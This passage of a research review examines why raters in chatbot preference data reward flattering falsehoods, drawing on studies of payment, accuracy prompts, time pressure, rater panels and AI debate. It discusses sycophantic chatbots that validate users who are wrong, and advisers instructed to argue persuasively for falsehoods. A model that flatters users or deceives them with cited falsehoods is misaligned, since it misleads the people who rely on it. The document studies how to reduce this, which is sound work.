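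In the first experiment, a correct judgment earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents. The second raised the stakes to 1.50 dollars each way. Payment reduced the partisan gap by 34% in the first and only 22% in the second, so the smaller sum had not been the obstacle. (The second used a different recruitment platform, so the drop from 34% to 22% doesn't mean that larger payments backfire.)

The comparison that matters for mixed pairs is between falsehoods that suited people's politics and truths that didn't.

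| Payment | Welcome falsehoods judged true | Unwelcome truths judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, first experiment | 52% | 40% |
| 10 cents per message | 42% | 47% |
| Flat fee, second experiment | 51% | 33% |
| 1.50 dollars per message | 45% | 39% |

Without payment for accuracy, participants believed welcome falsehoods more often than unwelcome truths, even though they were asked what was true. With real headlines, people asked about accuracy had favored the unwelcome truths, by 64% to 18%. The results probably differ because many false headlines are easy to recognize, while an altered research finding looks just like a real one. Users ask chatbots about both kinds of claim, but a capable model's falsehoods are more likely to resemble the altered research findings.

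Here payment did reduce belief in welcome falsehoods, contrary to what Rathje and colleagues found. At the higher stakes, though, the falsehoods stayed ahead.

A third experiment tested whether participants were relying on their politics only when they were unsure. Calling a message false now neither earned nor cost them anything, while calling a false message true cost up to 1.50 dollars. Unsure participants should have answered "false" more often as the penalty grew relative to the reward. Substantial bias remained under every payment scheme, and Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants held their mistaken beliefs sincerely and with some confidence. This rules out cheerleading as the main explanation but doesn't separate motivated belief from honest error, since either can produce a confident belief.

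Paying raters for accuracy is also difficult in practice because the developer must already know the right answer, and then has little need for the rater's judgment. Developers can mix in some pairs with known answers and pay bonuses on those, without telling raters which pairs they are. Paying raters for matching the majority would be easier but would reward them for sharing popular misconceptions.

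### Warning labels on chatbots

A warning about sycophancy is a more pointed accuracy prompt, because it tells people what kind of error to expect. In June 2026, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such labels on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as justified. A banner above the chat displayed one of three messages, or there was no banner:

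- The chatbot is AI, not human.
- It is AI and may agree with you and validate you even when you are wrong.
- The same warning, plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, and the longer one also lowered ratings of its answers. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning made people feel less understood by the chatbot, and neither significantly changed how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

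The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The warnings lowered people's sense of being right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only a little less than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. The first two estimates were not statistically significant, but they were also too uncertain to rule out an effect of 0.15, which the researchers had named in advance as the smallest they would care about. The labels clearly had no strong influence on judgment, though they may have had a weak one that the experiment was too small to establish.

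The result fits another experiment that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

Specific warnings may do no better than general ones. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a browser extension in which a second AI model checks each chatbot answer, flags problems such as flattery or overconfidence, and highlights where they occur. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said it made them more aware of possible harms, but this awareness didn't necessarily lead to discernible changes in how they used chatbots. A study this small could have missed modest changes.

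For preference data, a warning's effect on ratings may matter more than its effect on belief. If a warned user rates the flattering answer lower, the label is better even if the user still feels in the right. But a banner casts doubt on the whole chatbot, so when two answers appear side by side, the warning applies to both and the user still has to work out which one is flattering.

### Asking the reward model for the truth

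Developers can also give an accuracy prompt to the reward model. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for the truth, which led the preference model behind Claude 2 to choose fewer falsehoods about common misconceptions.

They also tested it on three other kinds of sycophancy: praising arguments the user likes, giving in to a wrong answer the user suggests, and going along when the user credits a poem to the wrong poet. For each prompt, the preference model picked the best of up to 32 answers. Its picks were consistently less sycophantic with the added exchange than without it. Even without the exchange, choosing from more answers reduced the second and third kinds of sycophancy.

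On the hardest misconceptions, where a model told to deceive wrote all the answers, the preference model without the truth prompt chose a falsehood about 75% of the time. A perfect judge that always preferred the truth would have chosen one about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets of answers contained no correction. So in about half of these cases, the preference model chose a falsehood when a truthful answer was available. Across all the misconceptions, the truth prompt closed only part of the gap between the preference model and the perfect judge.

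The improvement suggests that the preference model had learned more about truth than its ordinary scores reflected, much like a rater who knows better but isn't paying attention. But a model that had learned only to predict what pleases users would also score corrections higher once the user had asked for them. Similarly, raters given an accuracy prompt may choose the accurate answer because they think the developer wants them to. The distinction doesn't matter to a developer who only wants better labels.

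Changing the user's words may reduce sycophancy more than adding instructions. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and that sycophancy increased as users sounded more certain. Turning the statement into a question before the chatbot answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic.

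A developer could try the same with raters by showing them "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" in place of the user's confident claim. Raters would not see what the user believes, so they could not use agreement with the user as a shortcut. They would still have their own beliefs about knuckle cracking, and they could no longer judge how tactfully an answer corrects the user.

### Asking raters about truth separately

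The simplest prompt for raters is a reminder at the start of a session. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024) used an unusually direct reminder, because subtle prompts typically have small effects. Participants read that more than 80% of US adults think it very important to share only accurate content, were asked to consider accuracy, and rated one false headline. Such nudges worked where misinformation was rare. Raters may also be working where agreeable falsehoods are rare, since only 13% to 20% of the comparisons in the three preference datasets had exactly one answer flagged for inappropriate agreement. But a reminder that works over a few dozen headlines could easily wear off over a week of rating.

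Asking about truth on every pair should have a stronger effect. The rater first answers "Which of these is more accurate?", with options for "equally accurate" and "can't tell", and then "Which do you prefer?" This most closely matches the headline experiment in which people shared half as many false headlines when they rated accuracy first. The reduction might be smaller for raters, because the two responses in a pair already contradict each other. A "can't tell" option probably wouldn't remove much bias by itself, judging by how little the safe option helped in Stein and colleagues' experiments.

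The extra question would also help identify the cause. Suppose a developer randomly assigns raters to answer either both questions or only the second. Raters who answer only the second pick the falsehood in 58% of mixed pairs. Those who answer both pick it in 40%. In 30% of pairs they pick it after saying it was more accurate, and in 10% they pick it after saying the correction was more accurate. On these invented figures, inattention explains 18 of the 58 points, false belief 30, and a knowing preference for the agreeable answer 10. As with headlines, the 30 points would still combine honest error with motivated belief.

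A developer could extend this idea by asking raters to judge attributes separately, using a few of the questions that Sharma and colleagues put to GPT-4, such as which answer is more truthful, friendlier or more persuasive. The question about truth should probably come first, because crowdworkers in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues let their overall impression of an answer affect their judgment of its facts. Rathje's participants also judged accuracy less well when they had to think about what their party would like.

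Separate answers let the developer decide how much truth should count, a decision that a single preference question leaves to each rater. One way is to train one reward model on the preferences and another on the truth judgments, then add their scores:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{preference}} + k\, r_{\text{truth}}$$

Here $k$ is the weight the developer gives to truth. If raters prefer the falsehood in 58% of mixed pairs, its preference score is 0.32 points higher than the correction's. If 65% of the same raters say the correction is more accurate, the falsehood's truth score is 0.62 points lower. Any $k$ above about 0.5 then gives the correction the higher combined score.

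This works only if most raters recognize the truth when asked. If 65% of them sincerely believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the truth score also favors the falsehood, and raising $k$ makes the reward model favor it more strongly.

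## Time pressure and time to think

If raters pick agreeable falsehoods because they hurry, developers could give them more time. The two sides of the dispute over false news would disagree about whether this works. Pennycook and Rand would expect people who think longer to catch more falsehoods, including the ones they like. Kahan would expect the extra thinking to make people better at defending claims that suit their group.

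### Fast answers and considered answers

*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) tested these predictions by asking people the same question twice. About 600 Mechanical Turk workers judged 16 actual political headlines, half of them false. They had seven seconds to say whether each headline was accurate, which is about how long it takes to read one, while keeping a pattern of five dots in mind. Then they saw the headline again and answered with no deadline and no dots to remember. Another group of about 400 workers answered only once, at their own pace.

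After thinking, people believed false headlines less and true headlines about as much as before. This held equally for falsehoods that suited their politics and those that didn't. If people had used the time to rationalise, they should have believed headlines on their own side more, whether true or false. They still favoured their own side's headlines, but by almost the same amount as before (the estimated change was 0.004 in log-odds), and the margin of error rules out a change of more than about 4 percentage points.

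The hurried workers believed more false headlines than the workers who answered once, and fewer of the true headlines that suited the other side. In a mixed pair, both errors would make a rater more likely to prefer the congenial falsehood.

When people had first given a hasty answer, their second answers on headlines that favored the other side were still less accurate than those of people who had answered only once. A rater who makes up their mind at the first line of an unwelcome correction may likewise not fully overcome that first judgment by reading the rest.

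Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, used a six-second limit without the memory task. Their 760 American participants earned a small bonus for each correct judgment, and got 69.6% right with the limit and 72.7% without it. People accepted congenial headlines more readily than uncongenial ones, and the limit did not change this tendency. If raters weighed each claim in a mixed pair as they would on its own, these estimates imply they would pick the congenial falsehood about 25% of the time with the limit and 19% without it.

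The two experiments differ on true headlines. The time limit made Sultan's participants worse at judging both true and false headlines, while Bago's participants mainly became too trusting of false ones. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* supports Bago and colleagues' finding. The study sent people current headlines on their phones during the day, and its seven-second limit made false news seem more accurate but did not change judgments of true news.

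Some evidence also supports Kahan's prediction. Sultan and colleagues found a somewhat stronger partisan tilt in people who scored high on the cognitive reflection test when there was no time limit, but no clear link when there was one. This would fit the idea that reflective people need time to rationalise, but the difference between the two conditions could easily be chance. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, found that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at accepting facts that contradicted their own positions. On some topics, though, ability amplified motivated judgment, and more complex topics seemed to produce more of it. A two-paragraph answer about who was to blame in a divorce leaves much more room for building a case than a headline does.

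Extra time may also do little against a familiar falsehood, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Familiarity had by far the strongest effect on whether Sultan's participants called a headline true, and that effect was slightly stronger without the time limit.

### How long raters take

Raters get more than six seconds, but they also have far more to read. For He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, 32 professional annotators judged pairs from HH-RLHF. They averaged 56 to 57 seconds a judgment, and half of the judgments took less than about 48. (The researchers subtracted pauses of more than 30 seconds, which may have removed some slow reading along with the coffee breaks.)

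That is probably too short to read everything. When de Langis and colleagues sampled the helpfulness part of the same dataset, the prompt and two answers together averaged 356 words, or about 90 seconds of reading at an ordinary speed. If He's conversations were of similar length, the typical annotator skimmed. The time limits in the headline experiments were close to reading time, so those experiments may resemble ordinary rating more than one would think from the raw numbers.

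Harder material takes much longer. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a source document. A plain choice took about seven minutes (419 seconds), and the annotators still agreed only moderately (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, the task took 455 seconds, 9% longer. Once raters have read both answers properly, asking them to point out what is wrong adds little time.

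### Pay per item

A fixed fee per comparison lowers the hourly pay of raters who read carefully. de Langis and colleagues paid 3 dollars for a tutorial and ten pairs. Leaving the tutorial aside, a rater who spends one minute on each pair earns 18 dollars an hour, and one who spends two minutes earns 9. The rater who reads on to the studies of habitual knuckle crackers gives up half their wage. Paying by the hour removes this penalty, unless the developer also sets a quota. Chatbot Arena voters are unpaid, but they may be impatient to get back to their own question.

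A developer who threw away the fastest labels would lose many good ones, because some choices are easy. In the data from de Langis and colleagues, raters who disagreed with each other had read more slowly than raters who agreed (338 milliseconds a word against 315) and were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. Slow reading there looks more like a sign of a hard choice than of a careful rater.

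### The same choice three days later

Raters also disagree with themselves. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same answer after three days in 68% of the 75 pairs, with a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. Some of the changes may have been from a preference to "about the same", which is a smaller change than switching to the other answer.

If a rater picks one answer with probability $p$ on each of two occasions, independently, the two choices match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 68% when $p$ is 80%. So the result is roughly what one would expect from raters who have a fairly clear preference but still choose the other answer 20% of the time.

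These preferences were about answers to people's own questions, and many of the pairs had no right answer. Choices about plain matters of fact might be more consistent. But consistent choices can still be wrong, since someone who firmly believes the arthritis story can pick it every time.

### Evidence that builds up to a choice

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices between two options, explains why hard choices are both slow and inconsistent. In the model, the rater keeps a running tally that starts at zero. As the rater reads, each consideration moves the tally up, towards the agreeing answer, or down, towards the correction, with a lot of random variation. The rater chooses when the tally reaches a boundary at $+b$ or $-b$. The drift, $v$, is the tally's average direction and speed. The boundary $b$ measures caution, because a rater with a wider boundary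 needs more evidence before choosing.

If the jitter has a standard size, the model gives

$$P(\text{agreeing answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The probability is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with $d = 2bv$, but the response time adds information. Choices take longest when the drift is near zero, so a slow choice suggests that the two answers seemed about equally good, or that the rater is cautious.

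"Evidence" here means anything that moves the rater, including warmth. A developer who gets raters to take more time is in effect widening the boundary, and what this does depends on which way the drift points. Some invented cases:

| What moves the rater | Picks the falsehood, usual caution | Picks the falsehood, boundary twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations favour the correction | 20% | 6% |
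| The same, but the tally starts halfway to the agreeing answer | 47% | 12% |
| Considerations are evenly balanced | 50% | 50% |
| Considerations slightly favour the falsehood | 60% | 69% |

The row with the head start describes a rater whose first impression favours agreement but who would find the correction more convincing after reading it. Slowing down helps this rater a great deal. The last row covers raters who sincerely hold a false belief, raters who want the falsehood to be true, and raters who only ever compare tone. Extra time makes all of them more likely to pick the falsehood, because it gives them more of the same evidence.

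*Thinking in Vain* provides some support for this from reasoning experiments. In its model, a stereotype biases the drift itself, so thinking longer should bring sharply diminishing gains in accuracy. Pooled data from 2,428 people fitted this prediction, and longer thinking did little to correct errors among highly biased participants.

### Using response times to measure preferences

A developer could also use response times to estimate how strongly raters feel, which their choices alone don't record. Suppose 70 raters in 100 mildly prefer the agreeing answer and would each pick it 73% of the time. The other 30 know the subject and would each pick the correction 98% of the time. The agreeing answer then wins about 52% of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted to the choices scores it slightly higher. But the raters' average preference is for the correction, by half a point of reward.

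Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover that average. They assume that raters differ in drift but share the same boundary. A quick choice then suggests a strong preference, so their method gives it a large weight. They prove that the weighted average of the choices converges to the true average drift as data accumulate, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. They don't need to know the boundary beforehand, because they can infer it from the pattern of very fast responses.

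The assumption that raters share a boundary is worrying for mixed pairs. An inattentive rater who glances at the first line and clicks on the agreeing answer has a narrow boundary, and the method would treat the fast response as a sign of strong preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for raters with different boundaries. They tested the main method on simulated data and on choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Standard preference datasets for chatbots don't include response times, although recording them would take very little effort.

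In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to treat a rater's faster choices as stronger preferences. This worked well in simulations but not on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons by 227 crowdworkers that does record response times. It failed even though the researchers compared each worker only with themselves and grouped the answers by length. They suspect that extra questions were to blame, since workers also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it, which lengthened the times.

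The drift-diffusion model suggests a further reason. A rater who picks one answer 80% of the time should decide only about 13% faster, on average, than one who is completely torn. Individual decision times vary far more than that, with a standard deviation of about 80% of the average for a torn rater. Only very strong preferences are therefore visible in decision times, and differences in reading speed obscure even those.

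In the same study, agreement between raters was a much better signal of strength, and training on it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 points. Agreement would be a bad guide when raters share a popular misconception, because a reward model trained this way would learn the error more firmly.

Detailed logs of behaviour may be no better than response times alone. He and colleagues had AI models predict individual annotators' choices from examples of their past judgments. Adding records of clicks, scrolling and pauses made the predictions slightly worse, while adding the annotators' spoken explanations improved them.

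### Never considered, or considered and rejected

Response times might still help with the narrower question of whether a rater who picked the falsehood considered at all whether it was true. The useful comparison is between the rater's time on a mixed pair and their time on equally long pairs with no factual conflict.

| Rater who picks the falsehood | Time on the mixed pair | Reading of the correction |
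|---|---|---|
| Never considered truth | About as usual | Often stops early |
| Weighed both claims and rejected the correction | Longer than usual | Reaches the evidence |
| Was already sure of the falsehood | About as usual, or shorter | May stop early |

Conflicting claims slow a rater down only if the rater notices the conflict and finds it hard to settle. A rater who chooses the arthritis answer as quickly as they choose between two pasta recipes probably didn't weigh the claims against each other. Mouse tracking of the kind that de Langis and colleagues used would also show whether the rater got as far as the research on knuckle crackers.

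The inference fails for the confident believer in the last row, who looks just like the inattentive rater. A parent who has repeated the arthritis warning for years can dismiss the correction in two seconds. Asking raters about their beliefs some days beforehand would distinguish the two.

Long response times are ambiguous as well. The rater may have been thinking about tone rather than truth, or been interrupted. Even a rater who weighed the claims could have rejected the correction out of motivated belief or honest error. The students in Ditto and Lopez's study took longer to accept an unwelcome test result, but people also slow down when they honestly find a question difficult.

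Comparing how long a rater takes to make mistakes and correct choices gives another clue. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, if the drift and boundary stay the same, choosing the falsehood takes as long on average as choosing the correction. A head start towards agreement makes the falsehood choices faster. If raters were consistently quicker when they picked the agreeing answer, across pairs of similar difficulty, that would suggest first impressions were influencing their choices.

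Controlling how long raters have to choose would give more convincing evidence than interpreting their response times afterward. An experimenter could give some raters a short deadline on mixed pairs and make others wait before choosing. If the raters who had to wait picked fewer falsehoods, haste was part of the problem. Using separate groups would be better than asking each rater twice, because Bago's participants partly stuck to their first answers.

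### Stress and fatigue

Long hours and distressing material might also change what raters reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes this hypothesis, with five testable predictions and an audit plan. It reports no measurements of raters and draws no conclusion about how any particular chatbot was trained.

Its central argument is that the effects of raters' random moods cancel out over many labels, but the effects of working conditions don't if they push many raters the same way. Majority voting can then amplify those effects, just as it amplifies a popular misconception.

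We don't know whether strain affects people who compare chatbot answers in a similar way. Most public evidence of psychological harm concerns workers who label violent or abusive content. Some of them may move between that work and preference rating and carry the strain with them, but this is also conjecture. The proposed audit checks the answers of finished chatbots for traces of strain, such as strong emotional validation that comes very early. Raters who simply like warmth would leave the same traces, so finding these traces would not show that strain was the cause.

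Developers could run a more direct test on their own records by shuffling the order of the pairs and comparing each rater's choices at the start and end of a shift. That would detect ordinary tiredness, though perhaps not strain that builds over months. He and colleagues note that their own study lacked a formal survey of workload and fatigue.

### Which causes extra time would remedy

Extra time works well against one form of inattention, in which the rater stops reading after the warm opening line and misses a falsehood they would have recognised. It does not help a rater who reads every word but considers only which answer is nicer. That rater needs to be asked whether the answers are true. Without that question, more time may only make them surer of the pleasant answer.

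More time helps raters avoid honest errors when the answer is on the screen. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, and they could surely have used more. But a persuasive falsehood about knuckles contains no clue that another minute would uncover, so the rater needs a source to check it against.

The effect of extra time is least certain when raters' errors come from motivated belief. The headline experiments found that thinking longer neither reduced nor increased the partisan bias. A developer can reasonably expect that extra time won't change this kind of bias on simple claims, but has less reason to be confident about complicated ones.

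Where more time helps, paying for it may improve accuracy more than paying for more raters. In the drift-diffusion model, a rater who picks the correction 80% of the time would pick it 94% of the time with twice the caution, and would take about three times as long. For the same money, the developer could hire three hurried raters, whose majority vote would pick the correction 90% of the time. The developer has to make sure that raters spend the extra time reading. de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers, which raters skip most.

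## Choosing raters and giving them help

A rater who has heard since childhood that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will probably still believe it after an accuracy prompt and an extra minute of reading. A developer can instead show the pair of responses to a different rater, give the original rater a way to check the claim, or use an AI model to compare the responses.

### Reflective raters and expert raters

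If raters reward falsehoods through inattention, a developer should hire people who score well on the cognitive reflection test. If raters are making honest errors, people who know the subject would be better. The most useful evidence on both comes from fact-checking. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) took 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged as likely to need checking and had three professional fact-checkers research each one. Then 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening lines alone, spending about 36 seconds on each.

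Individual workers were often wrong, but averaging their ratings worked well. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. A politically balanced panel's average rating correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings about as strongly once the panel had 8 workers who could see the article's publisher, or 12 who couldn't. With 26 workers who saw the publisher, the panel rated a true article above an untrue one 86% of the time. This is the study's closest equivalent to a mixed pair, although the two articles usually had different subjects.

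Workers who scored in the top half on the cognitive reflection test or on political knowledge agreed with the fact-checkers more than those in the bottom half did. A panel of 26 from either top half did not do significantly better than an ordinary balanced panel of 26, but top-half panels needed only about half as many people to reach the fact-checkers' level.

A simple model of a panel's average rating explains why:

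$$\text{average squared error} = s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of raters, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the errors they make independently, and $s$ is the error they all share. Careful raters have a smaller $\sigma$, which reduces the effect of independent errors. Hiring more raters also reduces that effect, but neither approach changes $s$.

The knuckle story is largely an error that reflective people share with everyone else. They have presumably heard it as often as anyone, and in Pennycook and Rand's headline studies they were, if anything, more willing than others to believe plausible claims. Hiring them will save a developer money on false claims that a moment's thought can expose, but it will do little to correct the knuckle story.

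A rheumatologist probably doesn't believe the story, so expertise can reduce $s$. But experts are slow and don't always agree. The three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49% of articles, and in a trial round they could spend up to 30 minutes on each. Ten workers needed six minutes between them and cost about 90 cents in total. Users also ask chatbots about subjects as different as joints and probability densities, so no single kind of expert can judge every answer. It may make more sense to have experts settle a sample of pairs, which the developer can then use to test ordinary raters.

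Lay panels would probably do worse at rating chatbot answers than they did at fact-checking. The workers were asked about accuracy, so they had truth in mind, and most of the headlines were implausible. On articles that divided the fact-checkers, the panel's success rate fell from at least 90% to between 74% and 78%.

### Raters who do not share the user's belief

Choosing raters who don't share the user's false belief could counter both motivated belief and honest errors caused by prior beliefs. Twitter's Birdwatch, where volunteers fact-checked tweets, gives some idea of how opponents judge.

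Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand analyzed data from the programme's pilot. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a fellow Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to check a Democrat's tweet as a fellow Republican's. Still, when professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that volunteers had flagged as misleading, at least one professional agreed in 86% of cases. This test was lenient, since only one professional had to agree, and it didn't cover misleading tweets that the volunteers didn't flag.

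The volunteers also judged one another's fact-checks, which is closer to what a rater does. Democrats found 83% of fellow Democrats' fact-checks helpful and 43% of Republicans'. Republicans found 87% of their own side's helpful and 26% of Democrats'. The two sides can't both be right about whose fact-checks are better, so much of the gap must be bias.

Developers don't necessarily have to exclude keen partisans. *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey experiment and an analysis of Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch. More politically motivated people flagged more posts and did so with more bias, but they told true posts from false ones at least as well as other people did. The researchers think that the desire to be accurate and the desire to catch out the other side have additive effects, so false posts from the other side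 attract the most flags.

But a rater who disagrees with the user looks for faults whether or not the user is right. Suppose, as in the earlier example about author-coupled labelling, that people who hold a misconception choose the answer that repeats it 70% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 25% of the time. If a developer always sent prompts to raters who disagreed with the user, the answer that agreed with the user would win 25% of the time when the user was wrong. When the user was right, the rater would hold the misconception, and the agreeing answer would win only 30% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to contradict users in both cases.

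Assigning raters without regard to their beliefs avoids this. So does choosing raters who have no view on a claim, though the developer would first have to ask raters what they believe about each one.

### Balanced panels and who judges which prompt

A politically balanced panel uses people with opposite biases to cancel each other out. Suppose half of all users and raters lean left and half lean right. Each side picks a falsehood that flatters it in 55% of mixed pairs, and a falsehood that flatters the other side in 25%. (These figures are invented.)

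| Who judges the answers | Falsehoods that flatter the left win | Falsehoods that flatter the right win | Gap in reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters drawn equally from both sides | 40% | 40% | −0.41 |
| The person who wrote the prompt | 55% | 55% | +0.20 |

With independent labelling, raters from both sides judge every kind of claim, so one side's leniency offsets the other's harshness. Author-coupled labelling removes this balance, even if the developer recruits evenly from both sides, because only one side judges each falsehood. Both sides then err towards agreeing with the user, so their errors add up.

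In the earlier worked example, training at strength 5 on win rates of 40% and 55% produces models that agree about 5% and 54% of the time. To fix this problem, a site like Chatbot Arena would therefore have to show some visitors' prompts to other people. Attracting a more balanced mix of visitors would not fix it.

Balance also has limits when raters label independently, because it cancels only errors that point in opposite directions and are about equally strong. Allen and colleagues note that the two American parties are roughly equal in size, but where one group far outnumbers another, an average can mark the majority's falsehoods about the minority as true. Most everyday misconceptions also have no opposite error to cancel them. For example, people who are wrong about knuckle cracking nearly all believe it causes arthritis, and there is no comparable group who believe it prevents arthritis.

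Preference data provide only suggestive evidence for diverse panels. Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, tilts towards agreement much less than Chatbot Arena, but its instructions and prompts were different too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative pools of raters. They also suggest sorting existing comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid and how open the user was to correction, then reweighting them so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. This is cheaper and needs no new raters.

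Panels cost less if a developer uses them only for the comparisons that need them. Giving every comparison ten raters instead of one multiplies the bill by ten. An AI grader could instead pick out the 13% to 20% of comparisons in which exactly one answer is flagged for inappropriate agreement. If those comparisons got ten raters each and the rest got one, the bill would be about 2.2 to 2.8 times the original.

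### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers can also drop unreliable raters, and a common sign of unreliability is self-contradiction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't reflect a real preference. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers tested the effect of removing such people from PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher, so dropping the less consistent ones made the panel stricter.

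Some of the people removed may hold a legitimate, more permissive view of harm. The scale itself could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, since someone whose ratings are all close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained hardly any of the inconsistency, which is some reassurance that the filter doesn't remove one kind of person, though it does seem to remove permissive views of harm.

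A filter could also remove people for drawing sensible distinctions. In their overall count, Ghafouri and colleagues treated a difference of 15 points or more between similar requests as an inconsistency. But in four of the seven such pairs, one request was more harmful than the other, and most ratings of those pairs differed by 16 to 30 points in the right direction.

For mixed pairs, the larger danger is that a consistency filter keeps the raters who firmly believe the falsehood. Suppose 30 raters in 100 firmly believe the arthritis story and pick it 95% of the time. The other 70 are unsure and pick it 30% of the time. The falsehood wins just under half of the comparisons. The firm believers almost always repeat their choices, while the unsure raters often don't. If the developer removes the 50 least consistent raters, probably all 50 will be unsure raters, and the falsehood will then win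 69% of the time.

Testing raters on pairs with known answers would avoid this, at least for claims like those in the test. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models. They also doubt that inattention explains everything they found, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

### Sources and AI advice

Raters who make honest errors need information. The least information provided in these experiments was the publisher's name, which raised the correlation between lay panels and fact-checkers by 0.03 to 0.06. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* examines links to evidence, a stronger form of help, on social media. But a fact-check that people find helpful doesn't necessarily help them get the facts right, and a rater paid by the item has little reason to follow a link.

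An AI model could do the reading instead and write a critique of each answer. This would be quick, but the rater would then depend heavily on the critic, as Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

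In 448 sessions, the judge gave an initial answer and then questioned a single AI adviser, a version of GPT-4o that cited sources. The researchers had told the adviser which side to argue for, and that side was true about half the time. The table gives the share of judges who ended with the right answer.

| | Judge was right at first | Judge was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the truth | 90% | 75% |
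| Adviser argued for the falsehood | 49% | 19% |

A truthful adviser corrected three quarters of the mistaken judges, which is a large effect for people with settled views on a divisive subject. But an adviser who argued for the falsehood, using citations, persuaded half of the correct judges to abandon the right answer. Averaged over all sessions, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The value of a critic therefore depends mostly on how often it is right. These figures imply that judges would be correct about 84% of the time with a critic that always argued for the truth, and 37% of the time with one that never did. A critic that was right about 70% of the time would bring them to 70%. A good current model should be right far more often than that about popular misconceptions.

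The critic's errors could still be especially harmful in preference data. If the critic tends to favor answers that agree with the user, it will support them in exactly the pairs where the rater needs a warning. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the critic the question about knuckles and arthritis without the user's opinion.

### Debate between two AIs

Debate guards against a bad adviser by having two models argue for opposite answers, with the rater deciding between them. A mixed pair is a little like a debate, except that neither answer replies to the other. In a debate, the model arguing that knuckle cracking causes arthritis would have to respond to the studies of habitual knuckle crackers.

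Rahman and colleagues ran another 448 sessions with two advisers who argued over three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Those with mainstream views and those with sceptical views both gained about 7 percentage points. Debate clearly beat the single adviser among mainstream judges, but among sceptics the difference could be due to chance.

The gain from debate came more from protecting correct judges than from correcting mistaken ones. Among judges who were very confident at first, debate misled 13% of those who were right, while the single adviser misled 27%. Debate corrected only a third of those who were wrong, and the single adviser corrected slightly more. The sceptics judged 62% of the specific claims correctly before any help, so sceptical judges were not necessarily wrong.

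Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people with false beliefs more directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and chose ten unfamiliar subjects in science and technology. About half the people began with the wrong general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person judged one specific claim before and after either reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or going through another procedure.

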